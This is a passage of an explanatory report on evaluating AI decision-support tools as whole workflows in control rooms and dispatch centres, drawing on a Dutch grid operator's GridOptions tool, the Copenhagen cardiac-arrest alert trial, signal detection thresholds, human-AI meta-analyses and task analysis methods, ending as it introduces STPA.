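# How to evaluate AI decision support as a whole workflow in control rooms and other supervised operations

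## Supervised operations and the tools that advise or act in them

AI decision support is software that helps a person run an operation by warning of problems, predicting what comes next or recommending what to do. It is used in settings such as power grids, process plants, nuclear control rooms, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, hospital wards and military command. These are all supervised operations, meaning that a trained person watches a running process, decides when to intervene and is responsible for the result. This report uses "operator" for anyone in that role, including controllers, dispatchers, nurses and pilots.

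Whether such software improves the operation also depends on what people do with its output. Someone has to receive a warning, believe it, work out a response, clear it with colleagues and see it carried out. The workflow is this whole chain, from an event in the process, through the tool and the people, to an action and its outcome.

### A desk in a grid control room

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes a control room at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Koster shadowed the crew for the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and observed eight operators working on the regional 150 and 110 kilovolt network.

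All the desks face a wall of shared screens. The senior operator sits in the middle, and the regular operators each look after a region. The wall shows maps of the network, line loads, incoming alarms, electricity prices, supply and demand, and a rain radar. Each operator has six more displays. The core system is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects live measurements and raises alarms. Operators also use it to run "studies", which calculate what a proposed switching action would do. Separate programs hold the load forecast, the maintenance schedule and the messages to and from power producers. The forecast runs only every one to three hours. The phone remains essential, partly because switching can endanger nearby maintenance staff, so the operator has to coordinate with them first.

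Procedures determine what grid operators may do in each state of the grid. In the normal state, they monitor the grid and postpone maintenance that would cause trouble. In the alert state, they can ask producers to cut output, and can offer compensation to those who refuse. In an emergency, they can order cuts without anyone's consent.

Operators get much of what they know from the previous shift. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes the handover at a particle accelerator. Operators typically return after about 16 hours away. Their crew chief gives them a summary, the outgoing shift gives them a much fuller account, and electronic logs record almost every action taken in the room. The briefings also help them disregard some alarms, because people outside the control room are already dealing with the cause. Software without access to the briefings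 cannot tell which alarms these are.

### One overload, from first signal to action

Grid operators plan by the N-1 rule, which requires that if any single component fails, such as a line or transformer, the rest can carry the full load. This leaves about half of the physical capacity usable. Operators sometimes knowingly take the risk of running the load at 100 to 120 percent of the N-1 limit for a time.

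The event that Koster followed most closely began when an operator saw the load on one branch of the network rise to 110 percent. Before intervening, he looked on the map for nearby equipment that might relieve it. The forecast showed no congestion there, so he began to consider causes it had missed. At 120 percent, alarms confirmed that the load had crossed the threshold for immediate action. He worked out two ways to reroute the power and ran a study of each, but neither solved the problem. Redispatch, in which the grid company pays producers to change their output, would take too long, and a forced shutdown carried high risks.

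He decided to isolate a section of the network as a stopgap. A study confirmed that this would clear the overload but sacrifice N-1 security. He accepted that loss, specified the switching sequence and passed it to the regional manager to execute.

Once the section was isolated, he turned to a longer-term remedy. His first redispatch request did not cover the 50-megawatt surplus, so he entered a second with another producer. While he waited for both to take effect, he monitored the isolated section and searched for the cause. He found a facility that had declared an output of 0 megawatts but was producing 70. He still had to report the discrepancy so that someone could correct the forecasts.

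The operator made nearly every connection between systems himself. As Koster observed, the software displayed values and ran calculations on request. It did not suggest alternatives or point out that the forecast and the measurements disagreed.

### Supervisory control and the four stages of automation

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined it strictly in 1992. Under his definition, a computer controls the process in its own closed loop, measuring and correcting without help, while one or more people instruct it from time to time and continually receive information from it. An aircraft on autopilot fits that definition. In looser usage, the computer only has to relay measurements from the process to the person and commands from the person to the process. The looser usage covers the Dutch desk,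 where operators decide on the switching themselves.

Automation can take over different parts of such work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages:

1. **Acquiring information.** The machine senses and collects data. During the overload, SCADA did this when it brought in the line loads.
2. **Analysing information.** The machine works out what the data imply, as the studies did when they calculated the effect of each rerouting.
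3. **Choosing an action.** The machine generates options, ranks them or selects one. The operator did all of this himself.
4. **Carrying out the action.** The machine executes the choice. In the overload this fell to the regional manager, on the operator's instructions.

At each stage the degree of automation can run from none to complete, so a system may gather data automatically and still leave the choice entirely to a person. Parasuraman and his co-authors separated the stages because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They wanted designers to judge each degree of automation first by how it affects the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

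The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a colleague that models like the four-stage scheme may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The overload gives some support to that doubt, since the operator went back and forth between analysis and choice several times and acted before he knew the cause. The four stages are still useful for stating which part of the job a tool takes over.

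### Tools that advise and tools that act

An advisory tool gives warnings, predictions or recommendations and leaves every action to the operator. TenneT's GridOptions is one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter the control room of a transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid). Jan Viebahn of TenneT, a co-author of the paper, helped to develop the tool. Related software is more common. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found tools for optimising the layout of the grid partly developed and operational at 13 transmission system operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. Most of these tools need a support team to run the simulations and advise the control-room operators.

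GridOptions runs the evening before the day it plans. According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues in *GridOptions Tool*, it uses that day's forecasts to calculate the line loads under the possible configurations of nine substations. It discards configurations that would break the security limits and combines the rest into strategies, each of which specifies a configuration for every time step of the day. It keeps about 20 to 30 strategies that strike different balances between low line loads and little switching. A dashboard shows them side by side for the operator to choose from.

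GridOptions covers the first two of the four stages and part of the third. Its first deployment did less of the third stage than the design allows. The full calculation could keep operators waiting too long, and new strategies every day could have overwhelmed them, since they need to understand a strategy thoroughly before they apply it. So TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist. The software tested the shortlist against each day's forecast, and the developers planned to revise it less often, perhaps monthly, after going through the new strategies with the operators. Even the full version would probably have helped little in the overload that Koster watched, because it starts from the forecasts, and those had the facility that caused the overload at zero.

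An agentic system pursues a goal over several steps, choosing which information and tools to use, and may act subject to a person's approval or veto. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for energy systems, contrasts this with existing automation, in which each method performs one designated task. An agent could take over the dispatcher's whole work loop and run it continuously.

The example with the clearest division of authority comes from a laboratory. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs a campaign of measurements on a set of samples. The agent works at all four stages: it can check records and instrument status, analyse results, submit samples to the instrument and repeat failed measurements. A person approves the campaign's objective, method, candidate samples and budget, and the agent then proceeds within those limits without asking again. It cannot approve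 its own campaign, exceed the budget or delete records. The person can revoke its permission to act, cancel what it is doing, or press an emergency stop that freezes the campaign until someone deliberately releases it.

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) present a reference implementation of agents for power grids that combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real network. They published the code and a benchmark. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents that break a grid study into steps and submit the results to an expert in critical cases.

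An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of steps it takes in one task. Failures can accumulate along a trajectory and become visible only across many actions, which is one reason evaluating agents has special requirements. This also changes the supervisor's work. Sheridan gave the human supervisor five functions: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), supervising an agent consists mainly of planning and teaching before the run and learning after it.

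### Testing the tool and testing the work

A component test examines the AI model or the interface by itself, without operators doing the job. For GridOptions, it might check whether the fast load calculation agrees with the simulator TenneT uses in daily operation. A workflow-level evaluation tests the people, tool, procedures and process together and judges them by the outcome of the work. On a congested day, the outcome might be whether the lines stayed within their limits and how much redispatch that took.

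In the second case, the evaluator is interested in joint performance, meaning how well the operator and tool do the task together. This can be better or worse than either would achieve separately, so the evaluator needs to compare it with a baseline, either the human alone or the AI alone.

To explain why a workflow succeeded or failed, human-factors researchers use several concepts that describe the operator's side, each with its own measures. Outcomes alone do not provide this explanation.

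**Situation awareness** is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. In the overload, the operator had to see that the load was at 110 percent, recognise that the forecast had missed the overload, and anticipate what might help if the load rose further. Koster found that operators build situation awareness by forming a hypothesis about the grid and checking it in one system after another.

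**Workload** is how much of the operator's attention and time the task demands. During congestion, the operators at TenneT sometimes watched only the bar charts of line load, and information about longer-term problems hindered them. Advice that is useful in a quiet hour may therefore be a hindrance in an emergency.

**Reliance** is how far operators act on the tool's output. It is appropriate when they follow right advice and reject wrong advice. According to Leyli-abadi's group, GridOptions is meant to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by presenting evidence for and against a range of options, instead of a single recommendation that operators would simply accept or reject.

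**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow automated advice against contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation does not flag. The operator in the overload would have shown this bias if he had dismissed the 110 percent reading because the forecast predicted no congestion.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

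Taking over from automation requires more skill than running the plant normally, because by then something has usually gone wrong with the process. Manual skill fades with disuse, and operators develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. They also need a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly has no time for this and must decide on minimal information.

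Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also cannot check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

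As remedies, Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. The most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 reassessment, used case studies from three domains and found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

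The argument is weaker where operators still often do the work themselves. Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms keep them in practice, and the crew at TenneT dealt with several congestion events in the eight hours Koster was there. But the argument also applies to advisory tools. Bainbridge thought that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and in a less integrated way than when they work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Koster raises a similar concern about junior grid operators, who may have fewer chances to practise complex decisions if software regularly supplies the answer.

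## Why a component's accuracy does not predict the result of the workflow

An accurate tool can leave the work around it almost unchanged. Researchers at the emergency medical services in Copenhagen tested a model on old recordings of emergency calls, then ran a randomised trial with the same model on live calls. Together, the two studies show that the model could have contributed much more to the dispatchers' work than it did.

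### The test on recorded calls

Nurses and paramedics with six weeks' dispatch training take the calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which covers a region of 1.8 million people. When a caller describes someone whose heart has stopped, the dispatcher has to recognise this from the conversation, send help and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls, and dispatchers were missing about a quarter of them.

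Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, examined whether software could recognise cardiac arrest in calls better than dispatchers. They used a model built by the company Corti, which converts call audio into a textual representation and uses that to predict whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. The researchers trained and tested the model on calls from 2014, but never tested it on a recording used to train it. They compared its predictions with what dispatchers had recognised at the time, using the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry as the reference.

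The 108,607 calls included 918 cardiac arrests. The model flagged 772 of them, a sensitivity (the share of real events detected) of 84.1%. The dispatchers had recognised 665, or about 72%. The model's specificity (the share of other calls correctly left unflagged) was 97.3%, slightly lower than the dispatchers' 98.8%. The model was also faster, with a median time of 44 seconds against 54.

The dispatchers and the model both recognised 655 of the arrests. The model alone recognised another 117, the dispatchers alone recognised 10, and both missed the remaining 136. If the dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 782 arrests, or 85%.

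### The trial on live calls

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran the unchanged model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a call as a suspected arrest, a program randomly assigned the call to the intervention group, where a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, or to the control group, where the software only recorded the alert. Dispatchers who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance and a physician immediately, but they could ignore it.

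The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and then excluded 4,588, mostly because the registry showed no cardiac arrest, which left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and dispatchers started CPR instructions about equally often, in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it.

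The timing also suggests that the alert changed little. Dispatchers who saw it recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared. Those in the control group recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared.

The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from the alerts, but it does not rule out a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −2 to +7 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers in the earlier test. But the control group missed only 9.5% of its arrests, so even perfect compliance with the alerts could not have produced a difference that large.

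### Why the percentages have different denominators

Over all the calls that the model processed during the trial period, its sensitivity was 85.0% and the dispatchers' was 77.5%. These figures are based on a different set of arrests from the 93.1% and 90.5%, so comparing them does not show that dispatchers with the tool outperformed the model.

The 85.0% and 77.5% refer to all 1,110 confirmed arrests in 169,049 calls, including those that the model missed. The 93.1% and 90.5% refer only to the 654 arrests in the trial. The model's own sensitivity among these is 100%, because only calls that it had flagged could enter the trial.

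Flagged arrests are also easier for people to recognise. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the model flagged (85%), but only 10 of the 146 that it did not flag (7%). A conversation with few signs of an arrest is probably hard for both the model and the dispatcher. Restricting the trial to flagged calls therefore raised the dispatchers' recognition rate even without alerts, which is how the control group could reach 90.5%.

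The comparison between 85.0% and 77.5% shows that the model had the potential to help the dispatchers, but only the comparison between 93.1% and 90.5% measures the alert's effect on them.

### Why fewer than one alert in five was true

Only 17.8% of the model's alerts concerned a real cardiac arrest, although its specificity in the live calls was 97.4%. Bayes' rule shows how both can be true. The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate, which is how common the event is:

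positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In Copenhagen, 1,110 of 169,049 calls (0.66%) concerned a cardiac arrest. That is about 657 arrests per 100,000 calls, of which the model flagged 85%, or 558. It also flagged 2.6% of the other 99,343 calls, which makes 2,583 false alarms. Of its 3,141 alerts, 558 (17.8%) were correct.

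An alert raised the probability of an arrest 27-fold, but more than four out of five alerts were still false. Better sensitivity would hardly have helped, because even a model that caught every arrest with the same specificity would have been right in only 20% of its alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the specificity would have had to rise to about 99.4%.

The share of a detector's alerts that are true, its positive predictive value, depends on the base rate of the event, which differs between operations. If one call in ten concerned an arrest, 78% of this model's alerts would be true. Developers often increase the share of rare events in a test set so that they have enough to measure sensitivity. If they also calculate the positive predictive value from that set, operators will get far more false alarms than it suggests.

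Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had heeded every alert in both groups of the trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, a 2.7% increase in such dispatches. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the service can spare and what other patients lose by waiting, neither of which is measured by the model's accuracy.

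### Why the dispatchers did not act on the alerts

The researchers attributed the result mainly to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. They wrote that they should have given the dispatchers more training. They also thought that dispatchers needed more confidence in the model and that the model needed better specificity. The trial's design may have hidden part of the benefit, because the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts. They could have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on the calls in which the software suppressed them.

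*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis co-written by two of the trial's researchers, identifies lack of trust as a possible cause. The many false alarms could have eroded trust. The alert also did not show which part of the conversation had triggered it or how confident the model was, so dispatchers could not easily judge it and probably relied on themselves. They had some reason to, since their own suspicions of cardiac arrest were right 55.8% of the time. The paper cautions that explanations may not solve the problem, citing experiments in which they did not make people follow a model's predictions more often and made wrong predictions harder to spot.

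The trial did not test these explanations against each other, and its data suggest another. Dispatchers recognised nine out of ten flagged arrests without any alert, so a true alert usually gave them information they were about to get anyway. The remaining calls were difficult for reasons that an alert does not remove. Among the 2014 arrests that only the model detected, 8.5% of callers had no access to the patient, compared with 1.8% among those that dispatchers recognised. Under the protocol, a dispatcher who sees an alert should check again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, but a caller who cannot get to the patient may be unable to answer.

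Copenhagen put the system into production in autumn 2020 (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021, *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*), a few months before the trial results were published. The evidence has grown slowly since. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of how call-takers recognise cardiac arrest, and the Copenhagen trial was the only randomised one. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) still found that such systems need prospective and real-world evaluation before services adopt them routinely. The finding about dispatchers therefore comes from one city and one alert design, and a different display or better training might have produced a different result.

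### The best threshold for a detector with a human monitor

The Copenhagen model raises an alert when its estimated probability of an arrest passes a preset threshold. Developers commonly choose such thresholds based on the detector alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this method does not give the best threshold when a person has to respond to the alarms.

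In signal detection theory, a detector gives every case a score. Real events tend to score higher than everything else, but the scores overlap, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also raises more false alarms. The theory separately measures how well the detector tells events from non-events and how readily it reports an event, which the threshold determines. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) pointed out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together. An evaluator can therefore put all three on a common scale.

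Sorkin and Woods studied systems in which an automatic monitor alerts a human operator, as in automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. The operator may then examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. They modelled the operator and the automatic monitor as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. Their combined performance depended strongly on how the operator's monitoring strategy interacted with the alarm threshold. The threshold that gave the automatic monitor its best balance of detections and false alarms did not give the best result for the whole system. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could improve performance greatly by adjusting the automatic monitor to the operator's workload.

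In an invented example, 200 of 20,000 cases are real events, and an engineer can set a detector's threshold low or high. The operators are busy and heed a smaller share of the alerts when many are false.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 92% | 98% |
| Events flagged | 190 | 170 |
| False alarms | 1,584 | 396 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 11% | 30% |
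| Share of alerts heeded | 60% | 90% |
| Events caught | 114 (57%) | 153 (76.5%) |

The workflow catches 76.5% of events with the high threshold (0.85 detected × 0.90 of alerts heeded) and 57% with the low one (0.95 × 0.60). An engineer who looked only at the detector could reasonably prefer the low threshold, because it detects more events and its sensitivity and specificity have a higher sum (187 against 183). The low threshold would be the better choice for the workflow only if operators heeded more than about 81% of its alerts.

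The example assumes that operators catch nothing without an alert and heed true and false alerts equally often. Operators with time to check every alert properly could filter out the false alarms, so the low threshold might well be better for them. The right threshold therefore depends on how busy the operators are and may change during a shift.

Correlated errors can also mislead an evaluator who tests the person and the detector separately. In the 2014 Copenhagen calls, the model missed 16% of arrests and the dispatchers missed 28%. They tended to fail on the same calls, and both missed the same 15% of arrests. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 4%. Even a dispatcher who obeyed every alert would therefore have caught about 85% of arrests, rather than the 96% expected from independent errors.

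People also do not combine their own judgement with a machine's in the best way. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice could help. The experimenters gave participants a detection task with and without an automated aid, then compared their results with mathematical models that combine the two sources of judgement, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. The same comparison in a workflow study would show how much of the available information operators use.

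### What experiments with people and AI find on average

Copenhagen might have been an unlucky case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the widest check on this. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To make the results comparable, it used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

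People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with an advisory tool. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

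One experiment in their collection held the AI's accuracy at 73% and varied the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The interface and participant pool were the same for both tasks. An evaluator who knew only the AI's accuracy could not have predicted that its users would do worse than the AI in one task and much better in the other.

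Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 comparisons came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. In these, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding outlying experiments as a check reduced this loss to 0.20.

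AI agents carried out the search, selection and data extraction for this update, which adds a source of error. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a model from another developer review random samples, and it agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. They describe their own checks as too small to establish reliability. Still, the later analysis shows the same pattern as the earlier one, whose data did not come from this pipeline.

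The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This finding comes from exploratory comparisons that were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is weak support for adding explanations to a tool like the one in Copenhagen. The 2026 results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, a division few of the earlier experiments had used.

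These averages are weak evidence about any particular control room, because results varied widely between experiments, many participants were students or crowdworkers, and the tasks were often short. Supervised operations add procedures, colleagues and years of experience, which could make the combination of person and tool perform better or worse. Still, the averages show that an evaluator cannot assume that a tool that outperforms people will give the same advantage to the people who use it.

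### What component tests can still settle

Component tests are easier to run than trials of the whole workflow. The Copenhagen team could test the model on 108,607 recorded calls without taking any dispatcher's time or putting any caller at risk, while the trial took 16 months of live operation and yielded 654 cardiac arrests for analysis. Developers can also rerun the same recordings after every change to a model and attribute a change in the score to the model. If people took part in the test, practice and fatigue would also affect the result.

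Component tests also help to locate a fault. In live use, the model's sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, almost the same as the 84.1% and 97.3% on recordings. The model had not deteriorated on real calls, so the researchers could look for the problem in what happened after the alert. Without those figures, they could not have known whether the model was failing or people were ignoring its alerts. The component test needs repeating on live data because the laboratory performance of AI tools has been difficult to reproduce in clinics, as Cresswell, de Keizer and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*.

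The Copenhagen system did have one technical fault that the recordings could not reveal. The servers were too small, so the model processed only 74.7% of the calls received during the trial. The outages affected arrests and other calls alike, so the system as installed could have flagged only about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers themselves recognised. Testing the servers under a realistic load, which is also a component test, would probably have exposed this before the trial.

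A test on past cases can also show that a tool offers too little to justify a trial. If operators already recognise nearly everything it flags, even perfect compliance will gain little. Sometimes talking to the future users is enough to show this. Cresswell and colleagues mention a team that had developed an algorithm to predict atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disturbance, from electrocardiograms. Prospective users told the team that the information would not change their practice.

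A rough calculation for the Copenhagen tool shows what component tests cannot measure. The model flagged 85 of every 100 cardiac arrests. Dispatchers without the alert missed 9.5% of the flagged ones, so alerts could have helped them recognise at most about 8 more arrests in 100. Server outages reduced this to about 6. If the difference between the trial groups was real at all, the alerts led dispatchers to recognise about 27% of these, or between one and two arrests in 100. Tests of the model and the servers, together with records of what dispatchers recognise unaided, can provide every number except the 27%. Measuring that required dispatchers to take calls with the alert on their screens.

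## Mapping the workflow and setting the acceptance criteria

Before testing a whole workflow, an evaluator needs to decide which people and steps to include, find the points where good advice may not lead to good action, and write down what result would be acceptable. TenneT's GridOptions, which recommends ways to prevent congestion, is a convenient example because researchers have recorded both the operators' ordinary work and their use of the tool.

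### Drawing the boundary

The evaluator can set the boundary of the workflow by working backwards from the outcome. For GridOptions, the outcome is that the lines stay within their limits the next day without unnecessary redispatch. This depends on the forecasts, the calculation, the senior operator who chooses a strategy, the colleagues who carry out the switching and whoever is on shift when the plan is in force, so all of them belong inside the boundary. The weather and the electricity market also affect the outcome, but nobody in the workflow can change them, so the evaluator treats them as conditions and varies them between test days.

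Evaluators can easily draw the boundary too tightly. Operators consult GridOptions the evening before, so a test that ends when they pick a strategy stops hours before any overload could occur. The first version covers nine substations on the 110 kilovolt network, but Koster notes that switching at regional level can affect congestion on the 380 kilovolt backbone. An evaluator who measured only those substations might count an overload as solved when it had moved elsewhere on the network.

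The workflow test should also include the forecasts that another system produces, with their errors left in, because coping with those errors is part of the operator's job. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) proposes a uniform way to test grid data analytics software and applies it to congestion forecasting. That is a component test, which can establish how large the forecast errors are.

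### Describing the work as people do it

Everyday practice only partly follows management's rules for how an organisation should work (Herrmann, 2026, *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*). During the overload at TenneT, the operator departed from the standard sequence when he isolated a section of the grid. A test scored against the manual might have marked this as an error.

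Koster learned about such practices by asking the operators to think aloud where possible and saving his questions for quiet moments. He found that they look at electricity prices to judge whether congestion will clear by itself, because producers cut output when prices fall far enough. During an evaluation, an operator who does not act on a recommended reconfiguration may therefore have ignored the advice, or may have a good reason to wait.

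Koster's observations cover two half-shifts, which is enough to draft a workflow map but not enough for an acceptance test. The evaluator should also see night shifts, heavy maintenance days and several handovers, and use logs and incident reports for events too rare to observe. The operators should then correct the draft map.

### Choosing a method of analysis

In **hierarchical task analysis**, the analyst divides a goal into subgoals and then into the single operations people must perform to reach it, and adds plans that state their order and conditions. "Keep power lines within their limits tomorrow" might divide into checking the forecast, finding the overloaded hours, choosing a strategy, arranging the switching and monitoring the result. One plan might be to stop after the second subgoal if no hour is overloaded. An evaluator can then record times and errors for each step. The method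 suits work with a fairly stable order and is usually the best place to start, but it reveals little about why an operator prefers one option to another.

**Cognitive task analysis** identifies what a person notices, knows and weighs when making a decision. Analysts interview experts about past incidents or have them think aloud while they work. In the overload example, analysts would record that the operator looked for a backup because the load was at 110 percent, and that he suspected an unmodelled cause because the forecast had not shown the overload. The method is worth the effort where the result depends on judgement, especially where an operator might accept bad advice. However, experts cannot always report accurately how they decide.

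**Work domain analysis** describes what the controlled system makes possible, regardless of who operates it or in what order. The analyst links equipment to the functions it serves, and those functions to the purposes of the whole system. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite such an analysis for transmission grids. For GridOptions, it would show that opening a busbar coupler, a switch that joins two sections of a substation, can relieve a congested line but may also disturb the voltage. The tool's first version did not include voltage among its objectives, so an operator has to consider it separately. Work domain analysis is most useful for preparing tests of events that no procedure covers, but it does not give the sequence or timing of actions.

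An evaluator with a limited budget could apply hierarchical task analysis to the whole workflow and cognitive task analysis to the few decisions that the advice is meant to change. Work domain analysis is worthwhile when the test has to include unfamiliar events.

### A map of congestion planning with GridOptions

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of three senior operators working with GridOptions to describe the interaction in 20 steps. It applies the Joint Control Framework, which places each perception, decision and action on a timeline and assigns it a level of abstraction, from physical equipment up to the operator's view of the whole situation.

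The recorded sequence begins when the operator decides to analyse the next day and ends when he sees which switches to change. An evaluator also has to cover the forecasts that feed the tool and the switching and monitoring that follow, so the table includes them. The failures it lists are possibilities inferred from the design, not events the researchers observed.

| Point in the work | How the advice can fail | Measure |
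|---|---|---|
| Forecasts enter the tool | The operator later accepts a strategy calculated from wrong loads | Forecast minus measured line load, hour by hour |
| The tool calculates | Results arrive late, after the operator has settled the plan | Time left between results and the decision deadline |
| Operator opens the tool (steps 1–2) | The operator misses the advice by not looking | Share of congested days on which the operator opens it in time |
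| Operator selects day and data version (steps 3–4) | The operator misreads old results as current ones | Share of sessions with the right data |
| Operator looks for congestion (steps 5–10) | The operator misses or misreads an overloaded hour or line | Share of overloads the operator can name |
| Operator compares and chooses strategies (steps 11–18) | The operator wrongly accepts an unsuitable strategy, or rejects a good one | Acceptance rates for unsuitable and suitable strategies |
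| Operator reads the switching actions and passes them on (steps 19–20 and after) | The operator or a colleague misreads or misremembers an action | Share of switching orders that match the strategy |
| The plan is in force the next day | The operator notices too late that conditions have changed | Time from first deviation to a revised plan |

Step 4, where the operator loads the data, is the only action in the tool that determines what every later view shows. An operator who loads an outdated forecast can carry out the remaining 16 steps perfectly and still choose the wrong strategy. Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps when they already knew the switching actions. Counting skipped steps as errors would penalise operators for their experience, so the measure compares the orders with the strategy instead.

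Operators could realistically miss advice from a standalone tool that they have to remember to open. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators and found that past experience with outdated systems and too many tools contributed to their hesitation about automation.

Whether an answer is late depends on when the operator needs it. Viebahn and colleagues considered about an hour of computing acceptable for the first version, because operators use it the evening before. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a design for sudden outages that allows less than five minutes. Forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, but operators have less time to act on them, so an evaluator needs a separate time limit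 for each use.

### Turning unsafe control actions into test requirements with STPA

The map breaks the work into steps, but harm can occur even when every step goes as designed. The forecast can arrive on time, the software can calculate correctly from it and the operator can follow the procedure, yet a line overloads because a producer declared the wrong output. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

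1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that create a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

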